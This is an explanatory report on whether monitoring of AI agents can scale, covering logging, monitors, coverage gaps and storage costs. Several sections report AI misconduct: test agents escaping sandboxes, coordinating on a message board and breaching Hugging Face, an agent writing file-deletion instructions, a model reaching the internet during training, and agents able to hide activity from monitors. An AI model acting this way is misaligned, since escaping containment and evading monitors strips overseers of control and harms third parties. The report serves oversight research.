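# Whether monitoring and sensing infrastructure can scale to oversee advanced AI systems

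## What does it mean to monitor an AI system, and what would have to scale?

Monitoring an AI system means recording what it does while it runs, checking the records for signs of trouble, and acting on what is found. Developers commonly test their systems before release, but a test covers a limited set of situations, and the same model can give different answers to the same request. Monitoring covers what happens after release, when people and other software depend on the system. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use the term for any kind of measurement of a working system, from whether its servers stay up to whether it helps people flourish. Oversight of advanced AI depends on a narrower ability, that of a developer, a customer or a government to notice that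 a system is doing something harmful or forbidden in time to do something about it.

Monitoring is especially urgent for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent acts directly, whereas a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's bad advice. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

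### Five stages

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose AI agents sign up new clients. An agent verifies an applicant's identity, pulls a credit history and flags compliance risks. Suppose that midway through one application it also opens a different customer's file, for no reason related to the task, and then finishes the job correctly.

The first stage is sensing, which means detecting the event. For an agent, the sensor can be software at the points where the agent calls the model or a tool. *A²E* (2026) describes an engine for auditing agents that uses this method, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Next, the bank records the steps as a trajectory, which is the full record of the inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results from one agent's run. In A²E, every run writes to a central server, and a separate component fetches the records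 for evaluation.

A person or program then has to check them. The bank's agent delivered a correct approval, so a person who looks only at the final output will find nothing wrong. The stray file access appears only in the trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about faulty reasoning, neglected tools and endless loops. It recommends automatic alerts on features such as unusual sequences of tool calls, and having experts regularly read a sample. A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that does the automatic part by reading records of an AI system and flagging suspect behaviour.

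The flag goes to human review, where a compliance officer has to work out whether the agent had a legitimate reason to access the other file, for example because it belonged to the applicant's business partner. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that judging an agent's decision takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts. The last stage is response, in which the bank halts the agent, withdraws its access, corrects it mid-task or informs the customer. This stage is easy to forget. At workshops NIST held in 2025, one participant complained that it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly.

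The stages can run live or after the fact. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for live monitoring, in which automated systems follow an agent's behaviour and either stop it or call a person. This matters most for payments, deletions and sent messages, which are hard or impossible to take back. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), however, rarely watched their agents at work and relied on reviewing the results. The study suggests that this was because they handed over small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. If so, relying on later review will suit longer tasks less well, and some agents now run for hours or days.

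### What there is to watch, and who watches it

The text, reasoning and tool calls in the bank example are all behaviour. Behaviour is the most direct evidence of what an agent is up to, but reading it requires access to content that may include a customer's private affairs or a company's secrets.

Computation is the physical side of the same activity: the chips at work, the power they draw and the data that crosses the cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes mechanisms that include analog sensors to help account for computing power, taps on network cables, and re-running part of a workload (a computing job such as a training run or serving answers to users). A power reading can show that a large job ran without exposing its contents, but it reveals much less about what the job was for.

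Overseers can also watch for effects in the world, such as missing money, deleted files or user complaints. This evidence does not depend on the AI system's records, so it can expose gaps in them. But it tends to come late, and some effects may never be noticed. Rao and colleagues cite the worry that a harm might spread across thousands of people and be unobservable in any single case.

How much of this is available depends on who is monitoring. A developer monitoring its own systems can read the trajectories in plain text, put sensors where it likes and rewrite the software when a monitor misses something. An outside verifier, which checks what a data centre runs, perhaps on behalf of another government, starts with none of these advantages. The data centre's operator has trade secrets to protect and may have a violation to hide, so it will not simply hand over its data, and the verifier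 cannot rely on its logs without checking them.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this standoff in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Devices on the data centre's external cables would give the verifier only hashes, which are short fingerprints that can later show whether anyone changed the data without revealing it. The verifier could then pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the original data inside a secure facility, which would rerun the computation and check it against the rules. The scheme still involves sensing, recording and checking, but two parties who distrust each other have to share them. Ordinary companies face a milder form of the problem. Another participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance fails so often.

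### Coverage, recall, false positives and delay

Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that someone records and checks. Recall, as used here, is the share of incidents in the records a monitor reads that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that a monitor flags. Delay is the time from an incident to the response.

Suppose the bank's agents handle 10,000 applications a day, and 10 of those runs contain a real incident. The bank checks 80% of the runs, which gives 8,000 runs with, on average, 8 incidents among them. With a recall of 75%, the monitor flags 6 of these incidents. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 80 of the 7,992 harmless runs. Reviewers therefore open about 86 alerts to find 6 incidents. The other 4 incidents go undetected, 2 in runs the bank didn't check and 2 that the monitor missed. More than nine in ten alerts are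 false, even with a 1% false positive rate, because harmless runs outnumber bad ones by about a thousand to one.

The arithmetic assumes that incidents fall evenly across checked and unchecked runs. Anyone who knows which runs go unchecked can spoil that assumption.

Delay needs its own figure because a monitor can score well on the other three and still catch problems too late. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Even a flawless monitor would have taken longer than that if it ran overnight.

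### When does a stage scale?

A stage of monitoring scales if, as AI activity grows, its cost stays a roughly constant share of the cost of that activity and its coverage, recall, false positive rate and delay get no worse. A monitor that adds 5 cents to every dollar spent on agents meets the cost condition, because running a hundred times as many agents makes the monitoring bill a hundred times as large, which is still 5% of the spending on agents. A monitor that costs as much as the agent also meets it, although few companies would pay for one. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents. Whether a stage scales is therefore a separate question from whether it is affordable, though people often confuse the two.

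The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each per month. Five per cent of that is $650, enough for a machine check and some hours of a skilled person's time. The article puts the cost after optimisation at about $3,000 per agent, and 5% of that is $150. The monitoring software gets cheaper along with the agent because both run on the same kind of chips, but the reviewer's hourly rate doesn't fall. Human review can therefore fail the test even when the number of alerts per agent doesn't change.

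Some kinds of monitoring don't require checking a constant share of an operator's records as the operator grows. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier examines *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks expose the misreporting with 96% probability, however much data the site produces. But this holds only if the false records remain a steady fraction of the total. If there is one disastrous run among a million, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Catching rare single events requires checking nearly everything, so the number of checks again grows with the activity.

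Some obstacles to monitoring would remain even with a larger budget. A law may forbid a bank to keep a record, or a sensor may be physically unable to distinguish one workload from another. The verifier may have no access to the operator's secrets, or the monitored system may be capable enough to conceal what it is doing.

### What monitoring has to keep pace with

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites an estimate that AI providers worldwide process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Reading four words a second, more than a billion people would have to work around the clock to keep up. The available proxies suggest that demand is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power if these rates continue, but calls its own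 estimates highly uncertain.

First-hand figures on the number of agents are scarce, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. If a person had to watch each of those agents live, OpenAI would need about three watchers for every researcher. Its internal monitoring, which it expanded that summer after a security incident, has to grow as fast as agent use. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at list prices. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this kind of spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. A full year at that pace would mean a 4,000-fold increase, so growth has to slow, but until it does, nobody can plan the size of a review team around it.

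Hardware grows more slowly and more predictably. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing power of the largest data centre has grown faster, from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) in August 2024 to 300,000 the following June. Epoch AI estimates that this record doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. With efficiency gains included, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

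Monitors that run on chips can keep up with these rates, because whatever increases the supply of agents also increases the supply of monitors. Human experts cannot be added that quickly, since no profession trains two and a half times as many new experts each year as it did the year before.

### Complete records, unfinished machinery

One reason to think monitoring could keep up is that computers already produce more complete records than any human workplace does. Every instruction, line of reasoning and tool call in an agent's work passes through software that can keep a copy. *Taxi* (2026), which presents a system for analysing agents at scale, describes logging trajectories as common practice. Software engineers have also long used automated tools to monitor ordinary programs. Rao and colleagues describe a quickly growing market in monitoring tools for AI, though they caution that the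 older tools for ordinary programs do only a small part of the job.

The means of using the records lag far behind. Srikumar and Nguyen hold that monitoring infrastructure is not yet mature enough for the volume and complexity of agents now in use. The bank in their example would have to keep every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents, at a cost they call impractical, and other companies would hold much of the data without sharing it. According to *Taxi*, cost, rate limits and latency make it prohibitive to have language models read every trajectory at production volumes. Rao and colleagues collected similar complaints about expense, scattered logs and reviewers who cannot keep up.

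These positions are mostly compatible, since the first concerns sensing and recording and the second concerns what happens afterward. They conflict over whether a company can afford to keep everything. Srikumar and Nguyen give no price for this, although one can look up storage costs. The pessimistic evidence is also weaker than it first appears. NIST's evidence comes from remarks at workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers, which establish what practitioners find hard but not what it costs.

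The firmest number in Srikumar and Nguyen's own article supports optimism about scaling. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", programs that check a model's output for policy violations, once increased the computation needed to run the model by 23%, and now increase it by about 1%. Anthropic achieved this with a cascade, in which a check that uses little computation screens everything and a more intensive check examines what the first one flags. Srikumar and Nguyen add that most companies that deploy agents have not yet made the engineering investment this requires.

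## How much of what AI systems do is monitored now?

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It read everything an agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The monitor ran after the agent had acted, so it could not block an action, but the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

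SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had by then run for five months and checked tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan of its own. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, which a small team could handle, or one for every 20,000 trajectories if "tens of millions" means 20 million.

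Some of the findings were hard to interpret. One agent received hundreds of identical automated questions about the time, then began writing instructions telling whoever was asking to delete files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but a reader of the announcement thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

The 0.1% of traffic that OpenAI missed came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. Checking it would add only about 0.1% to the computing bill, so the obstacle is presumably the engineering work of connecting each unusual set-up to the monitor. If the missing share of trajectories is also 0.1%, at least 20,000 went unmonitored in the five months. They weren't a random sample, since people who build their own set-ups may well use them for unusual work.

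A coverage figure also doesn't show what share of problems the monitor detects in the activity it covers. OpenAI's main evidence on this was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, plus others. One reader, who was developing a benchmark for such monitors, objected that this was a low bar. Employees report what they happen to notice, and an agent trying to avoid detection might escape both them and the monitor.

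The OpenAI researcher who had announced the system replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor should catch it doing so because current models reasoned so openly and had so little control over what they wrote. The researcher added that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was now a high priority. The answer was reasonable in March, but how openly models reason and how well they control what they write can change. By October, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company held that its advanced models had gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals.

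### An outside count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, examine its internal monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives their estimates of how much traffic was "eligible", meaning that the system was set up to check it. They estimated 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is close to the company's own figure. Staff and internal software also run agents through the Responses API, a programming interface to OpenAI's models. For models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, they estimated that only about 75% to 94% of that traffic was eligible. Cross notes substantial uncertainty in both directions, and CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives the same range.

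Diario TI reports that about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Since 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible, the monitor may have checked about 89% of the total (0.992 × 0.90). The exercise also found ways agents could have kept some of their activity from the monitor. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of them.

These estimates describe the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the two groups worked. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the public saw only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Even so, the estimates are a reason to check whether a company based any coverage figure on what its monitor was connected to or on what the monitor read.

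### The Hugging Face incident

The March figure covered only coding agents. OpenAI also runs agents when it tests what its new models can do. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to have no internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 got out of their sandboxes, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and looked for solutions elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July,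 and OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its main training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding use, but not the evaluations involved in the incident. According to the accompanying technical report, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring effort on coding use and neglected research workloads. Only conventional security tools, which track things like network traffic and logins, could have detected what the agents were doing.

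But people did see warning signs. In late May an internal team observed an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. An alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or realise what the agents' communication meant, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs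 only after another alert, on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes from the technical report that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

Much of the technology that might have prevented the incident already existed. OpenAI had a monitor that could read the agents' reasoning, and was using it elsewhere in the company. It also had auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model examines risky tool calls before they go through. When OpenAI later tried auto-review on records of the incident, the feature flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Measuring a model's full abilities is a good reason to switch off safeguards that block its actions, but not a monitor that only reads, since that doesn't limit what the agent can do.

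The decision of 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the sensor had worked and the responders had correctly identified the source. More alerts of the same kind might not have changed the decision. But the day before, one of the agents had written in its reasoning about trying to create an administrator account, and a responder who had read that might have taken the suspicious network activity more seriously.

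OpenAI lacked some of the tools it needed. It is now developing software that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, and a mechanism that ends a run automatically if nobody answers an alert. It is also setting up a common monitoring baseline for its research environments. The agents had escaped through software flaws that nobody knew about. Better monitoring would not have closed those flaws, but it could have shortened the time the agents had to use them.

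### Would the monitor have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claimed in August that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the test in more detail. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors on, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the breach, ample time to stop a test.

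This is a retrospective test by the company itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI has also said that it used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitor should therefore do well on that incident, and its results there are weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one. Paging the security team also does not stop anything by itself, as the decision in June showed.

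Küsters goes further in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the European think tank cep, and argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because being able to detect trouble in a single trajectory is different from raising an alert in practice across millions of them. This seems right as a criticism of the replay. A monitor that is shown the records of a known incident doesn't have to pick them out from a normal day's traffic, and the replay doesn't measure how many false alarms staff would have had to check before reaching the real one.

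An incident in September provides better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. This answers part of Küsters's objection, because the monitor found the problem in live traffic and somebody acted on it. But it is a single success, and any escapes that nobody noticed are absent from the record. OpenAI's October post, as Diario TI points out, gives no numerical detection rates.

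### What OpenAI monitors now

After the break-in, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in an evaluation or reinforcement learning run. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship, the requirement extends to all other tool use. The company says it aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools.

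OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the extent of monitoring by late October. The table is based on Diario TI's account of the post.

| Activity | Share monitored | What happens with an urgent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | All | Pages staff at any hour |
| Evaluations and other internal tool use, models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | All | Pages staff in working hours |
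| Other internal workloads, models rated above GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most | Pages staff in working hours |
| Codex use inside OpenAI | All | Paging is switched off |
| Customers' use with tools, models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber ability | Requests through the Responses API, but not through the Chat Completions interface | Software can pause the conversation, and business customers can receive alerts |

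OpenAI promised in its August report to page staff around the clock for the most severe alerts, but there are too many false alarms to keep this up outside frontier training. Alerts from evaluations, where the July incident began, now page staff only during working hours. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from a Saturday to a Monday, largely outside those hours. OpenAI expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, but an automatic pause for when nobody responds was still in development in October. A monitor accurate enough to justify waking someone for every kind of workload is one technology that does seem to be missing.

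Monitored traffic is also checked to different depths. OpenAI's system starts with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). A language model then reads whatever the probes flag, along with a random 5% of the rest. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the language model. For the remaining traffic, 95% of what the probes pass as harmless gets no further check, so recall depends heavily on the probes. OpenAI has tuned them to flag too much rather than too little, and it can use the random 5% to estimate what they miss.

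The time between checks varies too. OpenAI is moving towards checking frontier training and internal Codex use at least every 30 minutes. That would be quick enough to interrupt a break-in that unfolds over days, as the one in July did, but too slow to prevent a deletion or a payment.

OpenAI monitors its systems less thoroughly when customers use them than when it uses them internally. It does not routinely pass customers' cases to its own human reviewers. It also honours agreements with some customers not to retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context for assessing an agent's actions.

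Gaps in coverage can also mislead a developer about how its models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's main ways of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. If a model misbehaves mostly in unmonitored settings, the measured rate of misbehavior will be too low.

### Other developers

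Other developers' disclosures are hard to compare with these figures because they describe different things. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, which write code and act on company systems. Google expects that overseeing them "will take increasingly costly measures". The roadmap describes what Google intends to do, and Srikumar and Nguyen give no figure for the share of activity that Google already checks.

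Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen all the traffic they protect, but checking a model's output for policy violations is a narrower task than judging whether an agent has stayed within its instructions. The bank's agent that opened the wrong customer's file might never write a sentence that such a classifier would flag.

The OpenAI researcher who announced the March system thought that other laboratories were behind in the resources, coverage and ability of their monitoring. The researcher works for a competitor of those laboratories and offered this as an impression, with a caveat. Later events suggest that OpenAI's problems with testing, at least, were not unusual. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during tests before release. It is unclear from these admissions whether any monitor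 was running at the time, so the incidents can't be counted as failures of coverage, as OpenAI's can.

### Businesses that deploy agents

A developer that monitors its own agents controls the model, the software around it and the records of both. A business that deploys agents usually controls only part of this, because other companies hold many of the records. In the bank example, the model's provider might record the calls to the model, while a credit agency records which files the agent requested. If the bank has asked the provider to retain nothing, the bank may have to keep the only lasting copy of what its agent and the model sent each other.

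According to Srikumar and Nguyen, businesses currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They recommend that companies monitor heavily where an error would be serious, instead of trying to record every step everywhere. For example, an agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications.

Their precedent is network security, where companies sample traffic because there is so much of it, for instance by logging one packet of data in every thousand. Sampling is good at revealing patterns that involve a lot of traffic, such as a computer sending out far more data than usual. But like the verifier's random checks, it would almost always miss a single event such as the bank agent's stray file access, so it suits low-risk agents better than high-risk ones.

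This kind of tiering works only if the company judges the risks correctly, and the Hugging Face incident shows how they can be misjudged. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on everyday coding. ExploitGym was an internal test with no customers, which could make it look less urgent, but it ran agents skilled at breaking into computers with deliberately reduced safeguards. A business that rates its agents only by their assigned tasks could make a similar mistake. An agent that summarises meetings belongs in the low tier if it can read only the notes, but in a higher one if its login also opens the payroll system.

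A company can start tiering on its own and switch on fuller logging for the agents it runs. Following an agent's work across several companies is harder because it requires a common format for recording which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. Srikumar and Nguyen want such a format to specify from the outset who may see the records and how long anyone may keep them, and they expect an industry-wide agreement to take time.

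## Could everything an AI system does be recorded and stored?

A company that can afford to run AI systems can usually afford to store the text they read and write, but storing the computation behind that text could cost more than the systems themselves. The difference depends on how many bytes an operator has to keep for each token, the unit of text a language model processes (roughly a short word or part of one).

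### A year of text

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the cost of storage for a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. They assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, so the whole data centre produces 200 million. The assumed rate per chip is close to that of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, whose own servers reportedly produce about 14,800 tokens a second from eight chips.

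Chatbots often send each token to the user as soon as it is ready, in a separate message that repeats details such as the model's name. Each message is about 200 bytes, so the data centre sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1.26 million terabytes a year. In early 2026 a 28-terabyte hard drive cost about €500, so the year's messages would fit on 45,000 drives costing €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues put this at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

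Capturing the data isn't a bottleneck either. Forty gigabytes a second is 320 gigabits a second, and companies already sell network cards and taps (devices that copy the data passing along a cable) that handle up to 400 gigabits a second.

The estimate leaves out the servers, electricity and backup copies that the drives would need. But even if these made storage ten times as expensive, it would cost less than a tenth as much as the data centre. Almost all of the 200 bytes are packaging, which a program could rebuild later. Four bytes are plenty to identify one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, and at that size the year's output shrinks to 25 petabytes, or about €450,000 of drives.

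These figures cover only what the models write, not users' prompts. If users sent 20 tokens for every token they received, the prompts would come to 80 bytes per output token, at 4 bytes each. They would add 40% to the packaged record and increase the bare one from 25 petabytes to about 530. The drives would still cost less than €10 million. Cankaya and colleagues treat prompts as negligible because they estimate that, even at this ratio, the packaging on the output would take up ten times as much space as the prompts, but they count each input token as a single byte. Images would add more, since a one-megabyte screenshot takes up as much space as 250,000 tokens.

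The same arithmetic works for the whole industry. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. At that rate, a year's tokens would take up 640 petabytes, which would fit on about €11 million of drives. Storage costs grow no faster than the number of tokens, because the bytes needed per token don't increase with volume. Storage would take a larger share of total spending if token prices fell faster than disk prices, but at €1 per million tokens, it adds only about 0.007%.

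### The computation behind the text

Activations, the model's internal numbers, take far more space to store than the tokens themselves. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, reports that the largest, V4-Pro, has 61 layers and lists of 7,168 numbers. At two bytes a number, a single token produces 61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes of activations, more than 200,000 times the size of the token itself.

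The table shows what the data centre would have to store if it ran V4-Pro at the same 200 million tokens a second.

| What the operator keeps | Bytes per token | Data per second | Data per year | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens with packaging | 200 | 40 GB | 1,260 PB | €22.5 million |
| Bare output tokens | 4 | 0.8 GB | 25 PB | €450,000 |
| Activations from one layer | 14,336 | 2.9 TB | 90,000 PB | €1.6 billion |
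| Activations from all 61 layers | 874,496 | 175 TB | 5.5 million PB | €98 billion |

The last row is 5.5 zettabytes, which would fill about six drives every second. Even if the data centre cost €10 billion, building a second one and running every job again would be cheaper than buying the drives. The real figure would be higher, because V4-Pro carries four parallel lists from layer to layer, which brings the total to 22 zettabytes, and each layer also computes many other numbers.

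Researchers do save activations on a smaller scale, to build tools for interpreting them. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 22 petabytes from small models. The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes from models up to a sixtieth of V4-Pro's size. Lieberum and colleagues trained each tool on only 4 to 16 billion tokens, which the data centre in the example would produce in 20 to 80 seconds.

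They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, but they were training hundreds of tools on the same data and kept returning to it. An overseer has little reason to return to most of what a model did. If storing a record costs a tenth as much as regenerating it, storage saves money only if overseers return to more than a tenth of what they keep. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories.

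*Llama Scope* (2024), a similar set of tools for another small model, did not save activations because they took up 4,096 times as much space as the text. Its software generated activations as needed, held them briefly in a buffer while the tools trained on them, and then replaced them with new ones.

A monitoring system can run a probe on the activations while they are still in the chip's memory and save only the probe's score. At two bytes a token, the score takes up less space than the text. The drawback is that a probe measures only what it was built to measure. An investigator who thinks of a new question after an incident has to recompute the activations.

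### Running the model again

A model's internal state can be recomputed from the stored text. DeepSeek already does this routinely when it trains its models. Its software logs each token as the model generates it, and if a machine breaks down, another can run the model over the saved tokens to rebuild that state. This is faster than generating the text again, because a model can process many known tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

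An agent's record also has to include what its tools returned, since a web page may have changed and a repeated command may have a different effect. DeepSeek runs its agents in hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at a time and logs every command and its result. When a job restarts after an interruption, the software uses the saved results of finished commands instead of running them again, which avoids, for example, deleting something twice. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the logs can also be used to reproduce any past session. DeepSeek built much of this to avoid losing work, so a developer can have good commercial reasons to keep complete logs even if it has no interest in oversight.

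Getting exactly the same numbers the second time is harder. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A chip that serves a language model handles many requests together in a batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the software adds numbers in whichever order is fastest for each batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the service. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with showing in 2025 that batch size was the main reason models gave varying answers even on settings meant to remove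 randomness.

Exact recomputation therefore requires much more than the prompt. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if it gives bit-for-bit identical results whenever five things are the same: the model's weights, the number formats, the hardware and software, the prompt, and the starting state of the sampler, the component that picks each token. Few systems meet this standard, so Cankaya and colleagues would also have the operator log which requests shared a batch and how it divided the work among its chips. These extra records are small, and even the model takes up little space. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each, a single drive could hold eight complete versions of it.

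The software for getting repeatable results from a model is less ready than the storage hardware. Qin and colleagues tested the modes meant to give repeatable results in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, with two configurations of each. Three of the four configurations matched perfectly in every test on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on another, Gemma 3 4B.

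One of those tests closely resembles recomputing from a log. Qin and colleagues had a model write a response, then compared the numbers it computed while writing with those it computed when reading the finished response back. On Gemma, the numbers matched in at most 5 of 384 comparisons in three of the four configurations, and in half of the comparisons in the fourth. Existing software therefore handles this way of recomputing badly, although it takes little compute.

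Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. DeepSeek says it has achieved repeatable results in its much larger models with little overhead. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, checks the result with a fixed order of sums, and redoes any part that differs. Its overhead depends on how much of the traffic has to be repeatable. This suits a company with a few sensitive customers, but not one whose verifier may ask for any record at random, since all of its traffic would then have to be repeatable.

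Recomputed activations usually differ from the originals only in the last few digits, so a developer investigating its own agent can feed in the saved tokens and get results close enough for most purposes. But an outside verifier has to decide whether a small discrepancy is a rounding difference or a sign of cheating, and any tolerance gives a dishonest operator some room to hide things.

Older records are a problem for both. *BlockLock* (2026), another system for repeatable output, guarantees identical results only for a fixed combination of hardware, software, numerical precision and batch layout. An operator that replaces its chips after five years can't exactly reproduce its older records unless it keeps some old machines running. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that software could imitate the old chips, but so far researchers have modelled only individual components this way.

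### Why businesses still find logging expensive

A large data centre can store its output for less than 1% of its cost, yet Srikumar and Nguyen call full logging impractical for a bank. These conclusions differ partly because they are based on different costs. Cankaya and colleagues count the price of a bare drive, about 1.8 cents a gigabyte. A bare drive is enough for an operator that has to produce a few records on request and knows where each one is.

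A bank needs to search its records, for example to find every run in which an agent opened a particular customer's file. Without an index, it would have to read its drives from end to end, which takes about 39 hours for a full 28-terabyte drive at 200 megabytes a second. Commercial log services index records as they arrive and keep them on machines that can return search results in seconds. They charge for this as well as for the disk space.

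Even so, a log service would have to be very expensive to make storing text unaffordable. Suppose the bank pays €1 for every million tokens of new text that its agents read or write. A gigabyte holds 250 million tokens at 4 bytes each, so the bank pays €250 to process one. To add 5% to that bill, the log service would have to charge €12.50 a gigabyte, 700 times the price of bare disk.

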